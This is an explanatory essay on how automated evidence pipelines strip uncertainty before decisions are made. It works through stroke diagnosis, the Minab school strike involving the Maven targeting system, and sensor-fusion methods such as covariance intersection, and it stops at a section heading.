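# How AI Processing of Evidence Hides Uncertainty from Decision Makers, and How to Preserve It

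## What uncertainty is, and what is lost when evidence is condensed

AI systems now handle much of the evidence that doctors, intelligence analysts and military commanders act on. They merge sensor readings, filter documents, turn patient records into risk scores and summarize long files. A pipeline is the sequence of automated and human steps that evidence passes through between its source and a decision. A handoff is the point where one step passes its output to the next, or to a person. Each step makes the evidence shorter or simpler, which is usually its purpose. Each step can also discard information about how uncertain the evidence was, and the decision maker then cannot tell a well-supported finding from a weak one.

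Suppose a woman arrives at an emergency department with dizziness and slurred speech, probably from a stroke, and the doctor is considering a drug that dissolves clots. The drug is dangerous if she is already bleeding inside the skull, so she has a brain scan. The radiologist writes that no bleeding is visible, that the patient moved during the scan, and that the back of the skull is too blurred to judge. Software condenses the record for the doctor and shortens the scan report to "CT head: no bleeding seen", which is correct but leaves out the blur. The doctor gives the drug, and a small bleed in the blurred region becomes a large one. If the summary had mentioned the blur, the doctor would have repeated the scan first.

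Anyone who checked that summary against the record for false statements would have found none.

### Four things the doctor may need to know

*Opportunities and challenges of AI-systems in political decision-making contexts* (Tretter, 2025) reviewed a decade of books with "uncertainty" in their titles and found that the word's meaning shifts with the discipline. For anyone building a pipeline, it is more useful to know that a single item of evidence can carry uncertainty from several sources at once, and that some of that uncertainty may be impossible to resolve (*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, 2024). Separating four kinds of uncertainty helps because a decision maker would respond differently to each.

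| What may be uncertain | In the stroke case | What the doctor can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in the world | Some patients bleed after the drug even when a perfect scan was clear | Weigh the odds; no further test removes them |
| Gaps in knowledge | The bleed is either there or not, and the blur hides it | Scan again |
| Error added by the processing | The software dropped the radiologist's remark; it could also have misread it | Open the original report |
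| Evidence that never arrived | A blood-clotting result is still in the laboratory | Find out what is outstanding, and wait or telephone |

Statisticians distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in knowledge. Both exist before any software processes the evidence. Processing can then introduce errors and leave out evidence, and these problems are harder to notice because readers can't tell from a summary alone whether something is missing.

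A single number can blend all four. Suppose the software had given the doctor a 5% risk of bleeding. The right action would depend on where that figure came from. It might be the rate of bleeding among thousands of earlier patients with clear scans, in which case another scan would be a waste of time. But it might be a guess made when part of the skull wasn't visible, in which case another scan would be urgent. Intelligence agencies try to deal with this by stating likelihood (how probable the event is) separately from analytic confidence (how well the evidence supports that figure).

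### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Many pipelines do pass on a probability, and people usually check whether it is calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of the cases given a 70% probability, about 70% turn out to be true. Calibration is desirable, but a pipeline can be perfectly calibrated and still discard most of what the reader could have learned from the evidence.

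Calibration does not measure resolution, which is how well the stated probabilities distinguish cases where an event is more likely from cases where it is less likely. A forecaster who knows only that it rains on 30% of days, and so forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning, is well calibrated over the years but has no resolution.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950, responds to both. For each case, take the stated probability p, subtract the outcome o (1 if the thing turned out true, 0 if it did not), and square the result. Then average over all N cases:

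Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Suppose 500 strong cases each have a 90% chance of being true, and 500 weak cases each have a 60% chance. Then 450 of the strong cases and 300 of the weak ones turn out true, or 750 of the 1,000. An earlier step can tell the two groups apart, but a later step reports every case as "75%", either because it can't distinguish them or because somebody designed it to give one figure per batch.

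Reporting 75% for every case is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 750 of the 1,000 cases are true, but it gives a worse Brier score than reporting the two groups separately. With separate reports, the strong cases average 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 and the weak cases average 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, for an overall score of 0.165. With 75% for every case, the score is 0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75² = 0.1875.

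The difference comes entirely from lost resolution. For any report on a set of cases, the Brier score equals a base-rate term, plus the calibration error, minus the resolution. The base-rate term is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 regardless of what is reported, and the calibration error is zero in both versions. In the separated version, each group sits 0.15 away from the overall average of 0.75, so the resolution is 0.15² = 0.0225 and the score is 0.1875 − 0.0225 = 0.165. Averaging the groups reduces the resolution to zero, so the score is 0.1875.

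The rise of 0.0225 in the score, though small, matters to somebody who acts only on cases rated above 80%. The separated report would lead them to act on the 500 strong cases, 450 of which are true. If they saw only the 75% report, they would act on none and miss all 450 true cases.

It is worth adding a third version, in which a boastful system keeps the groups apart but calls them 99% and 70%.

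| Report on the 1,000 cases | Calibrated | Brier score | Cases acted on above 80% | True cases reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | Yes | 0.165 | 500 | 450 |
| 75% for all | Yes | 0.1875 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% and 70% | No | 0.174 | 500 | 450 |

The overconfident report fails a calibration test that the 75% report passes, yet it has the better Brier score and leads this reader to the right actions. It can also be corrected, because anyone with a record of outcomes can discover that "99%" means 90% and relabel it. The 75% report can't be corrected this way unless someone has kept the information that distinguished the 90s from the 60s.

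So a buyer who asks a vendor only for evidence of calibration can't detect this kind of compression. A Brier score alone isn't enough either, because a faultless system would also score 0.1875 on 1,000 cases that really were all 75% likely. Detecting the compression requires scoring the same cases before and after the step that condenses them, which means keeping the probabilities that went into that step.

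### Why an ideal reader never gains from condensing

No method of condensing evidence, even one more sophisticated than averaging, can leave an ideal reader better off than the full evidence does. The argument goes back to *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), in which the statistician David Blackwell treated a source of evidence as an "experiment", meaning a set of probabilities for what one would observe under each possible state of the world. He counted one experiment as more informative than another if, for any set of possible actions and losses, a decision maker with the first can match every pattern of expected losses achievable with the second.

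In the stroke case, suppose the best the doctor can do with the summary is to follow some rule, such as "give the drug if the line is 'no bleeding seen'". If the doctor had the radiologist's full report instead, they could run the summarising software on it and apply the same rule to the resulting line. Whatever the true state of the patient, the actions and losses would have the same probabilities as before. The doctor can therefore do at least as well with the full report as with the summary, and any benefit from using the remark about blurring is an additional gain. This holds even if the software is partly random, because the doctor could reproduce the same randomness.

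A signal produced from another signal, without any new observation of the world, is called a garbling. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) states that garbling can lower a decision maker's expected utility but cannot raise it.

In 1951 Blackwell could prove the converse only for two possible states of the world. Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with a finite number of outcomes, and Blackwell (1953) removed that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the modern form of the result, which is that one signal is a garbling of a second exactly when every rational decision maker, with any prior beliefs and any losses, does at least as well with the second as with the first. So if a processing step removes something that nobody can reconstruct from its output, the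 removal harms at least one possible decision, even if the designer did not have that decision in mind.

The 1,000 cases fit the theorem exactly, because anyone can average 90% and 60% into 75%, but nobody can recover them from the 75% alone. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online lecture, describes the same relation in terms of the reader's beliefs. A more informative signal spreads the reader's probabilities further apart around the same average, as 60 and 90 lie on either side of 75. The lecture also gives an equivalent test, due to the statistician Morris DeGroot, in which the more informative signal leaves less expected uncertainty on every measure that is a concave function of the probabilities. One such measure is p(1 − p), which averages 0.165 for the separated report and 0.1875 for the merged one, the same as their Brier scores.

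Merging the figures harms only readers whose cut-off for acting lies between 60% and 90%. A reader who acts above 50% acts on all 1,000 cases under either report and loses nothing. A reader who acts above 70% has the opposite problem from the one who waits for 80%. Because the merged figure is 75%, this reader also acts on the 500 weak cases, 200 of which are false. The step that merged the figures had no information about any reader's cut-off.

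Blackwell's ordering is partial, so it leaves many pairs of signals unranked. If one summary of a scan keeps the size of a tumour and another keeps its position, neither is necessarily a garbling of the other, and which is better depends on what the surgeon has to decide. No single summary of a file may be best for every purpose.

The argument is also limited to processing that uses only the signal. A model trained on a million scans adds information the doctor lacks. Blackwell's ideal reader already knows how probable each observation is under each state of the world, but real doctors don't, so they may learn something from a risk score that they could never have worked out from the images. That is a strong reason to supply the score, but not to withhold the images, since an ideal reader given both can ignore either.

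### The reply from limited attention

Real readers also have limited time. A doctor with ten minutes and a 200-page record can't do what the ideal reader does, and may well decide better from a good one-page summary than from a record there isn't time to finish. Herbert Simon, the economist and organisation theorist, called for "intelligent information-filtering systems" for this reason in 1971.

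*Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) models a well-meaning sender who decides what information to make available to a reader. The reader then decides how much of it to take in, which requires mental effort that grows with the square of the distance the reader's beliefs move. The sender wants the reader to decide well but does not take that effort into account.

The example is an exam in which the right answer to each question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student can answer with any number in between, and loses marks according to the square of the error. In this model, a distinction is worth the student's attention only if it changes the answer enough to cover the cost of that attention. Telling "true" from "false" moves the answer by 2. Telling "true" from "uncertain" moves it by only 1, although the student's beliefs have to change just as much.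 Under the model's condition, learning to tell "true" from "uncertain" is therefore worthwhile only if the cost parameter is at most 0.5, whereas learning to tell "true" from "false" is worthwhile up to 2. Between those values, a student who has all the material will neglect some of it, and not necessarily the parts the teacher would choose. The teacher can then get better answers by removing some distinctions in advance.

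The teacher's best policy is not always to pass on doubts. When attention takes fairly little effort, the best policy presents some true or false answers as uncertain. When attention takes a fairly large effort, the best policy pushes the uncertain answers towards one side. This second policy closely resembles hardening, the rewriting of a tentative statement as a definite one. Lipnowski and colleagues also point to work on courts by Lester, Persico and Visschers (2012), which gives examples of a judge reducing sentencing errors by keeping some evidence from a jury.

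This result supports condensed reports less than it first seems to, because the theorem applies to a model reader who knows the sender's policy. The student who sees "uncertain" knows that some of those questions have definite answers and adjusts, so the student's beliefs stay right on average. But the doctor who reads "no bleeding seen" does not know what rule the software used for leaving things out. The model's sender also knows which decision the reader faces, while whoever configures a summariser for a whole hospital often does not.

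There is a sharper point about yes-or-no questions. With only two possible states, Lipnowski and colleagues find that full disclosure is always best, because the only thing the information can do is separate one state from the other, and the reader can't spend attention on the wrong issue. The 1,000 cases are of this type: each is true or false. Their model therefore offers no defence of the 75% report. (A different cost of attention might. The authors note that Bloedel and Segal model the effort of deciphering a message, where their own model deals with the effort of processing data.)

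People have limited attention, but when one program passes its output to another, rounding 90% and 60% to 75% saves no one any reading. Even on the doctor's screen, leaving out a detail can save very little, since "Back of skull too blurred to judge" is only seven words. A busy reader's limited time is a strong reason to keep the other 199 pages of the record off the screen, but it does not justify destroying detail that a later reader may need for a different decision.

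### Uncertainty absorption

Organisations were condensing evidence, and losing doubts, long before they had software to do it. In their 1958 book *Organizations*, Simon and the political scientist James March called this uncertainty absorption. It happens when people draw inferences from a body of evidence and pass on the inferences instead of the evidence. For example, a clerk reads customers' letters and tells a manager that customers are unhappy. The manager can trust the clerk or not, but has little chance of checking without the letters. March and Simon saw that this gives a good deal of influence to whoever absorbs the uncertainty, because everyone further up works from that person's conclusions.

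The book became a standard work. *60 Years of March and Simon's Organizations* (Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues, 2019) counted more than 29,000 citations to it, but found that later scholars had drawn selectively on its ideas.

Careful people can also lose uncertainty when they condense evidence, as happened before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Foam struck the shuttle's wing during launch in January 2003, and a team of engineers had three days to assess the damage. According to slides from NASA, the team had no information on the actual damage, and its tools were very sensitive to their inputs and were used far outside the range of their test data. The assessment cited high uncertainty and listed cautions about the assumptions and tools, but it still indicated "no safety of flight issue". That was wrong, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. Unlike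 the software in the stroke case, which deleted the doubt, the engineers had written their doubts down, but they had also supplied a conclusion that anyone could repeat without mentioning those doubts.

AI systems now absorb some of the uncertainty that clerks and engineers used to absorb. In *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, Hekler and Buettner (2026) observe that most diagnostic AI systems give a yes-or-no output or a risk score without an explanation. One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which uses patients' electronic records to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A doctor who doubts a colleague's summary can call the colleague, but has nobody to ask about a bare score. Tretter lists "false illusions of certainty" among the main dangers of using AI to support political decisions. In *Knowing Enough to Be Dangerous*, Leonardi and Leavell (2026) use the term "artificial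 certainty" for a problem that experts face when they use AI for decisions and planning.

Decision makers need to know how strong the evidence is, and if nobody tells them, they have to guess. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, makes this point about human experts, but it also applies to software.

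## Tracing where uncertainty disappears between the source and the decision

Anyone who builds, buys or approves a pipeline can look for lost uncertainty before it does harm. They can follow one real item of evidence, such as a single scan, through every handoff to the decision, and record in a simple table what went in and what came out at each one. Official system diagrams are a poor guide to the handoffs because they rarely include the nurse who retypes a result or the analyst who pastes a sentence into a slide.

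The record needs six fields. Here they are for the stroke case, at the handoff where software shortened the radiologist's report.

| Field | What to write down | What went in | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | The finding, in its exact words | No bleeding visible; back of skull too blurred to judge | "CT head: no bleeding seen" |
| Probability or spread | A percentage, a range, or a word such as "possibly" | None given | None given |
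| Age | When someone last observed the thing itself | Scan at 02:10 | Today's date |
| Source | The person or instrument behind the finding | One scan, one named radiologist | "CT" |
| Dependence | Other evidence that shares its source or its possible errors | The radiologist had read the referral, which suggested a clot | Nothing |
| Searched but not found | Where someone looked, for what, and what they couldn't cover | Looked for bleeding everywhere except the back of the skull | Nothing |

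The radiologist never gave a probability, so the software didn't remove one, and anyone who wants one has to ask the radiology department. The software did drop the remark about the blur, which was in its input but not in its output.

The age of a record is easy to misjudge because many databases store the date it was last saved, which can be years after anyone last checked the thing it describes. A reader who knows the date of the last check can estimate the chance that the record is now wrong. For example, if 2% of buildings of some type change their use each year, a label that was correct when last checked has a 2% chance of being wrong after one year and about an 18% chance after ten (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Without that date, a reader can't tell which labels are more likely to be out of date.

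The last field shows whether a finding was looked for and not found, or never looked for. Suppose 10% of patients like this one are bleeding, and a scan reveals 95% of the bleeds in any region it shows clearly, with no false alarms. If a clear scan of the whole head shows no bleeding, the chance of a bleed falls to about 0.6%, which is 0.10 × 0.05 divided by (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90). If the blur hides the region where 40% of bleeds occur, the scan misses 43% of all bleeds (1 − 0.6 × 0.95), and the chance of a bleed after it shows nothing is about 4.6%. Both scans could be accurately reported as "no bleeding seen", but the risk is about eight times as high after the blurred one.

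### Looking for cases that the output cannot tell apart

Once the table is complete, the next step is to look for two bodies of evidence that call for different decisions but could produce the same output. If a step turns evidence e into output f(e), this means f(e₁) = f(e₂) but the best action given e₁ differs from the best action given e₂. The two scans are an example if the doctor would give the drug at a 0.6% risk but repeat the scan at 4.6%. Both scans are reported as "no bleeding seen", so whatever the doctor does on reading that will be wrong for one of the two patients.

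Any step that shortens evidence gives the same output for many different inputs, and most of the time this is harmless. Leaving out the scanner's model number may change nobody's treatment. To find the harmful cases, the person filling in the table has to know what the reader will decide and roughly where the reader's cut-off lies, which usually means asking. A practical way to search is to go down the six fields and change one at a time. (Running such pairs through a live system is the matched-pair test, which belongs with the testing of the whole pipeline.)

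Tracing back from the decision to its sources can only find evidence that reached the decision. It therefore helps to also list every place that holds information about the item, whether or not it connects to the pipeline, and trace forward from each.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian harm in war, reports at least 157 deaths, the vast majority of them children. Iranian state media gave a total of 182.

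Anyone with satellite pictures can check what the site was. The school is close to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base and was once inside it. A Washington Post analysis carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the wall around the school to 2015 and its separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Amnesty International dates the wall to between 2013 and 2016. Pictures from December 2025 show dozens of children in the yard, according to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), which retells a CNN investigation.

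The evidence that the missiles were American is also strong. They were Tomahawks, which munitions experts said Iran does not have (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*). The New York Times reported that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the US at fault. But as of September, the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility (The Yeshiva World, *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, 2026).

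The evidence for how the school became a target is weaker. It comes mostly from anonymous sources describing an inquiry that the Pentagon has not published. Three of their claims concern uncertainty that was lost.

Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises the version in the Los Angeles Times. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its database entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

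In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Kaine (2026) expects the Pentagon to explain why the analyst's concerns "were ignored", which implies that somebody with the power to act had read them. If Bloomberg's account is right, no such person had, so a rule telling commanders to take analysts' doubts more seriously would have made no difference.

CNN reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, repeats the finding and two sources' explanation for it, "expediency" in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. Harici adds that a senior officer had to approve each target before it joined the strike list. Analysts had been trying to update thousands of records, starting with moving targets and sites that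 threatened American forces, and did not update the entry for the facility beside the school.

The people deciding saw general warnings that the data was old, but they did not see the tool containing the 2019 note, which raised a more specific doubt. If many of the targets carried such a warning, it could not help them tell a school from an unchanged barracks, whereas the 2019 note could have.

Bloomberg's September report cites officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review. According to Erfan's account of that report, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), they found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike. Erfan's headline names only AI, which hardens a finding of several contributing factors into a claim about one cause. The findings of a United Nations mission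 were hardened in a similar way. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the mission cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The summary of Jagran's *ईरान-अमेरिका युद्ध* (2026), a Hindi news story, omits that qualification and reports that the UN has called the strike a war crime.

News reports also form a pipeline, so counting them would exaggerate the support for these claims. Harici, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) and Common Dreams all describe the bypassed warnings, but all depend on CNN's three sources. Kaine's letter relies on public reporting for the 2019 note. That note has slightly better support than the bypassed warnings because Bloomberg and CNN each reported it, though they may have spoken to the same people.

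The handoffs, as far as these accounts go, look like this.

| Handoff | What went in | What came out | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's tool to target database | A 2019 note that the site had changed | Nothing | Unnamed people, through Bloomberg and CNN |
| Later reviews to target database | Unknown | The old military label | Unnamed people, through Bloomberg |
| Target database to strike list | The label, and a warning about old data | An approved target | Three unnamed people, through CNN |
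| Target database to Maven, the AI targeting system | Unknown | A recommendation to strike the site | Bloomberg, as EconoTimes relays it |
| Final human review | Unknown | The site stayed on the list | Practice that military experts described to the news site Semafor |

A naval building in 2013 and a walled-off school in 2026 produced the same database entry, although only the naval building was a lawful target. Reports disagree about the age of the evidence. Harici describes records more than ten years old, whereas The Decoder cites the New York Times for imagery seven years old. They could both be right, since a label and the image attached to it can have different dates. If the image was from about 2019, it would already have shown the wall, which was enough to raise doubt about the outdated label. Kaine writes that the military kept revalidating the school as a target. A new validation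 date can make an old observation look more current than it is, so the age field should hold the date of the observation.

### What Maven's users could see

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines many handoffs in one product. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a description of the system by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. He said Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into a single picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a given target and generated plans of attack, including which munitions to use.

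Accounts differ on how much the AI did to choose targets. The Decoder reports that Maven, which included Anthropic's model Claude, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* describes a smaller role for Claude, which does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

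It is not known whether Maven showed its users how old the data on the school was. CNN's sources say the warnings were in the databases, but those warnings may not have carried over into Maven. The right fix depends on whether they did. If Maven displayed the warnings, the system preserved the uncertainty and people overrode it. If it displayed only a marker on a map, the data's age was lost when the data passed from the databases to Maven, and an officer who looked only at Maven would not have seen a warning.

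Maven's accuracy figures measure object recognition, but the reported failure at Minab was an outdated label on a building, which even a perfect object recogniser could have passed on unchanged. The figures are also old. In Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time.

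The final review could also miss outdated information. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that human reviewers would have checked the targets in the final 24 to 48 hours. If something seemed wrong, they would usually send the target for computer vision analysis, which compares satellite images to detect changes. It is unclear whether anyone requested this for Minab. A reviewer who had only the old information had little reason to request the analysis, even though it could have revealed the change.

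### The case for human causes, and the turn to more AI

Semafor's sources blame people for the strike, and much of the other reporting supports them. Commanders bypassed the warnings. The unlinked tools and the ageing database would have been a problem with or without AI. The Decoder notes that in the mid-2010s some American target data for Syria was already 10 or 20 years old. Before the war, cuts reduced Central Command's civilian-harm specialists from ten to one, according to Harici, and ProPublica reports that the Pentagon had dissolved its wider civilian-protection mission. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting career field had withered over two decades.

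American procedure includes an optional check, called target vetting, on the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable for a commander to skip this check on the first day of a campaign. It is unclear whether anyone carried it out for Minab.

The best argument for giving AI a share of the blame is that it speeds up targeting. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal count of more than 3,000 targets hit in the first days. When a system proposes targets faster than analysts can update the records, more targets are based on old data, even if the system itself makes no mistakes. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough for control once AI shortens the time available to intervene. David Petraeus, a retired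 general, believes that a human made the final decision at Minab, according to EconoTimes. That may well be true, but it doesn't establish what the human could see or how long they had to look.

The institutional explanation is stronger on present evidence. The unlinked tool and the bypassed warnings are specific failures that can be explained without AI. "Overreliance on AI" is vaguer, because it could mean that Maven replaced a check analysts used to make, or only that it let commanders move too fast for the checks they still had.

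The full inquiry might settle this. Cohen reports that Central Command has restricted access to what investigators learned from interviews, and that as of early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a noteworthy strike. A US official, however, told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the failures went back years. Either way, few of the people still choosing targets could learn from the interviews, so this is another handoff where evidence was not passed on.

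Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, The Yeshiva World reported in September. The expansion makes some sense, because software can check every target without waiting for a reviewer to become suspicious. The Decoder describes a proposal for software that would compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. At Minab, such a check might have made up for the missing 2019 note, since the school's outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth.

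It would do much less about the warnings that commanders bypassed. An AI-generated flag that an officer can dismiss just as easily offers little extra protection. A stronger design would use deferral. Any target with an observation older than a set limit would stay off the list until someone supplied a recent picture, and the system would record the name of anyone who waived the rule. The check's output also needs the six fields. "No civilian building found" means little without the map that the software searched and its date. And if the software takes the building's type from the same old database, its agreement with the database is not independent confirmation.

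### Early use of Maven in Somalia

Minab is a single case, so it can't show whether systems like Maven make civilian harm more or less common. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation published in November with The Intercept, examined Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017 at an airbase that US special forces used. Maven's models had been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Shabibi found that civilian harm rose after Maven's introduction, and found no evidence that the system had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, as its advocates claim it does.

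The result weakens the advocates' case more than it establishes the opposite one. The US keeps secret how many strikes Maven aided, so the analysis has to compare the periods before and after the system arrived. Anything else that changed at about the same time could produce the same pattern. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, which could have increased deaths by allowing more strikes, by making each strike riskier, or both. Iraq and Syria can't serve as comparisons without Maven, because the system arrived there in the same month. Maven may have caused some of the increase, but it is also possible that harm would have risen further without it.

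Shabibi also describes a strike in which Maven's role is better documented. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm, then opened a second review and never released the results.

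If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. But the detection could have been the same whether the vehicle was full of fighters or farm workers, and those two cases call for opposite decisions. To learn whether detections like this one lead to more civilian deaths, researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven and compare them with similar strikes from the same months that didn't.

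## Combining sensor signals without claiming too much certainty

Maven is one of many systems that merge readings from several sensors into a single picture. Two noisy measurements of the same thing, properly combined, give a better estimate than either alone. The standard method also estimates the uncertainty of the result, but that estimate can be badly wrong even when every sensor works as designed.

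Suppose a ship's radar puts a buoy 100 metres away and a laser rangefinder puts it at 105. The radar's errors have a variance of 4, meaning that their average square is 4, so a typical error is about 2 metres. The rangefinder's variance is 1. Each reading gets a weight of one divided by its variance, so the rangefinder counts four times as much:

Fused estimate = (100 × 1/4 + 105 × 1) / (1/4 + 1) = 104

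Fused variance = 1 / (1/4 + 1) = 0.8

If the two instruments' errors are independent and average zero, no other weighting gives a smaller variance.

The second formula does not use the readings. If the rangefinder had shown 150 metres, the fused estimate would be 140 and the variance would still be 0.8. A gap of 50 metres between two instruments this accurate means that one is broken or they are measuring different objects. Someone who receives only "140 metres, variance 0.8" can't tell that the readings disagreed, so the fusion step should also report the size of the disagreement.

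### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, repeats this calculation as an object moves. First it predicts where the object will be at the next reading, and raises the variance because the motion is partly unpredictable. Then it fuses the prediction with the new reading:

New estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K = prediction variance / (prediction variance + measurement variance)

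If a second of drifting adds 1.2 to the buoy's variance of 0.8, the prediction has a variance of 2. A new reading that also has a variance of 2 makes K equal to 0.5, so the filter moves halfway from the prediction to the reading, and the variance falls to 1. When a filter tracks several quantities at once, such as position and speed, it replaces the single variance with a covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each quantity and measures how much their errors vary together.

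Engineers have to specify how noisy the sensors are and how unpredictable the motion is. If they set these figures too low, the filter reports too small a variance. *Weak in the NEES?* (2018), a paper on setting them automatically, calls such a filter "optimistic".

### When estimates share an error

The formula for the fused variance also assumes that the errors are independent. Take two radars that each measure a distance with a variance of 4. If their errors are independent, the average of the two readings has a variance of 2. But suppose both radars rely on the same faulty clock, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The variance of the average is then

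(4 + 4 + 2 × 0.8 × 4) / 4 = 3.6

A fusion program that assumes the sensors' errors are independent reports a variance of 2 square metres. Its 95% interval extends 2.8 metres either side of the estimate, when it should extend 3.7. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the interval contains the true value about 86% of the time, so it misses nearly three times as often as it should.

Adding more radars with the same clock makes the overconfidence worse.

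| Radars fused | Stated variance | Actual variance | How often the "95%" interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3.6 | 86% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 3.36 | 66% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 3.28 | 51% |

Going from two radars to ten barely improves the estimate, because averaging can't remove an error they all share. But the stated variance falls by four fifths.

Estimates can also become dependent when a network passes them around. In the networks that *Low-Dimensional Topology of Information Fusion* (2014) describes, each station fuses its own sensor readings with its neighbours' estimates, so one reading can reach the same station by several routes. Suppose station A takes a reading with a variance of 4 and sends it to B and C. Each fuses it with its own reading, also with a variance of 4, and gets an estimate with a variance of 2. Both send their estimates to D, which treats them as independent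 and reports a variance of 1. The true variance is 1.5, because D has counted A's reading twice.

This is double counting. Intelligence analysts face the same problem when two reports come from one informant. None of the four stations has a faulty sensor, and D can't detect the problem from the numbers it receives. If each message listed the readings behind it, D could count A's reading once and reach a correctly stated variance of 1.33. Such a list is a form of provenance, and it's the best remedy where a network can carry it, but tracking every dependence is often impractical in large networks. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) identifies reused maps as another source of unknown dependence, because two robots that rely on the same map will share its errors.

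### Covariance intersection

In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a method for fusing two estimates when nobody knows how far their errors are related. They called it covariance intersection. Let a and b be the estimates, and A and B their covariance matrices. The formula, as *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives it in slightly different notation, is

P⁻¹ = ωA⁻¹ + (1 − ω)B⁻¹

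x = P(ωA⁻¹a + (1 − ω)B⁻¹b)

Here x is the fused estimate, P is its stated covariance, and ω is a number between 0 and 1, usually chosen to make P as small as possible. Ordinary fusion adds both estimates at full weight, so it counts any information they share twice. Covariance intersection avoids this by scaling their weights by fractions that add up to one.

For the two radars, 1/P = ω/4 + (1 − ω)/4 = 1/4, so the method reports a variance of 4 whatever the value of ω. With equal shares, the actual variance is 3.6, and it would be at most 4 for any correlation. *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) explains that this guarantee holds only if neither input understates its own variance. If a radar reports a variance of 4 when the real figure is 9, covariance intersection carries that error into the combined estimate.

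The method overstates uncertainty when the sources are independent. The average of the two readings then has a variance of 2, but the method still reports 4, which makes its interval 41% wider than necessary. A crew allowed to act only when it knows a position to within 3 metres would wait, even though the data were good enough to act on. *State Estimation* (2026) explains that this happens because the method treats all the data as totally correlated and can't use any independent information in them.

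For a single quantity, covariance intersection never gives a smaller variance than the better of its two inputs. It is more useful when the sensors have different strengths. Suppose one sensor has a variance of 1 from east to west and 9 from north to south, and the other has the reverse. Covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 in each direction, much lower than the 9 in each sensor's weak direction, though ordinary fusion would give 0.9.

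Knowing part of the dependence recovers much of the loss. *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) analyses a variant that divides each error into a part the sources may share and a part that is certainly independent. For the two radars, an engineer might know that the clock can account for at most 3.2 of each variance of 4. With ω at one half, the variant doubles the 3.2 to 6.4, adds back the independent 0.8 to make 7.2, and then fuses the two estimates as usual. The fused variance is 3.6, which is exactly right. Finding out where shared errors come from is therefore useful even if nobody can measure the correlation itself.

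### Checking the stated variance against real errors

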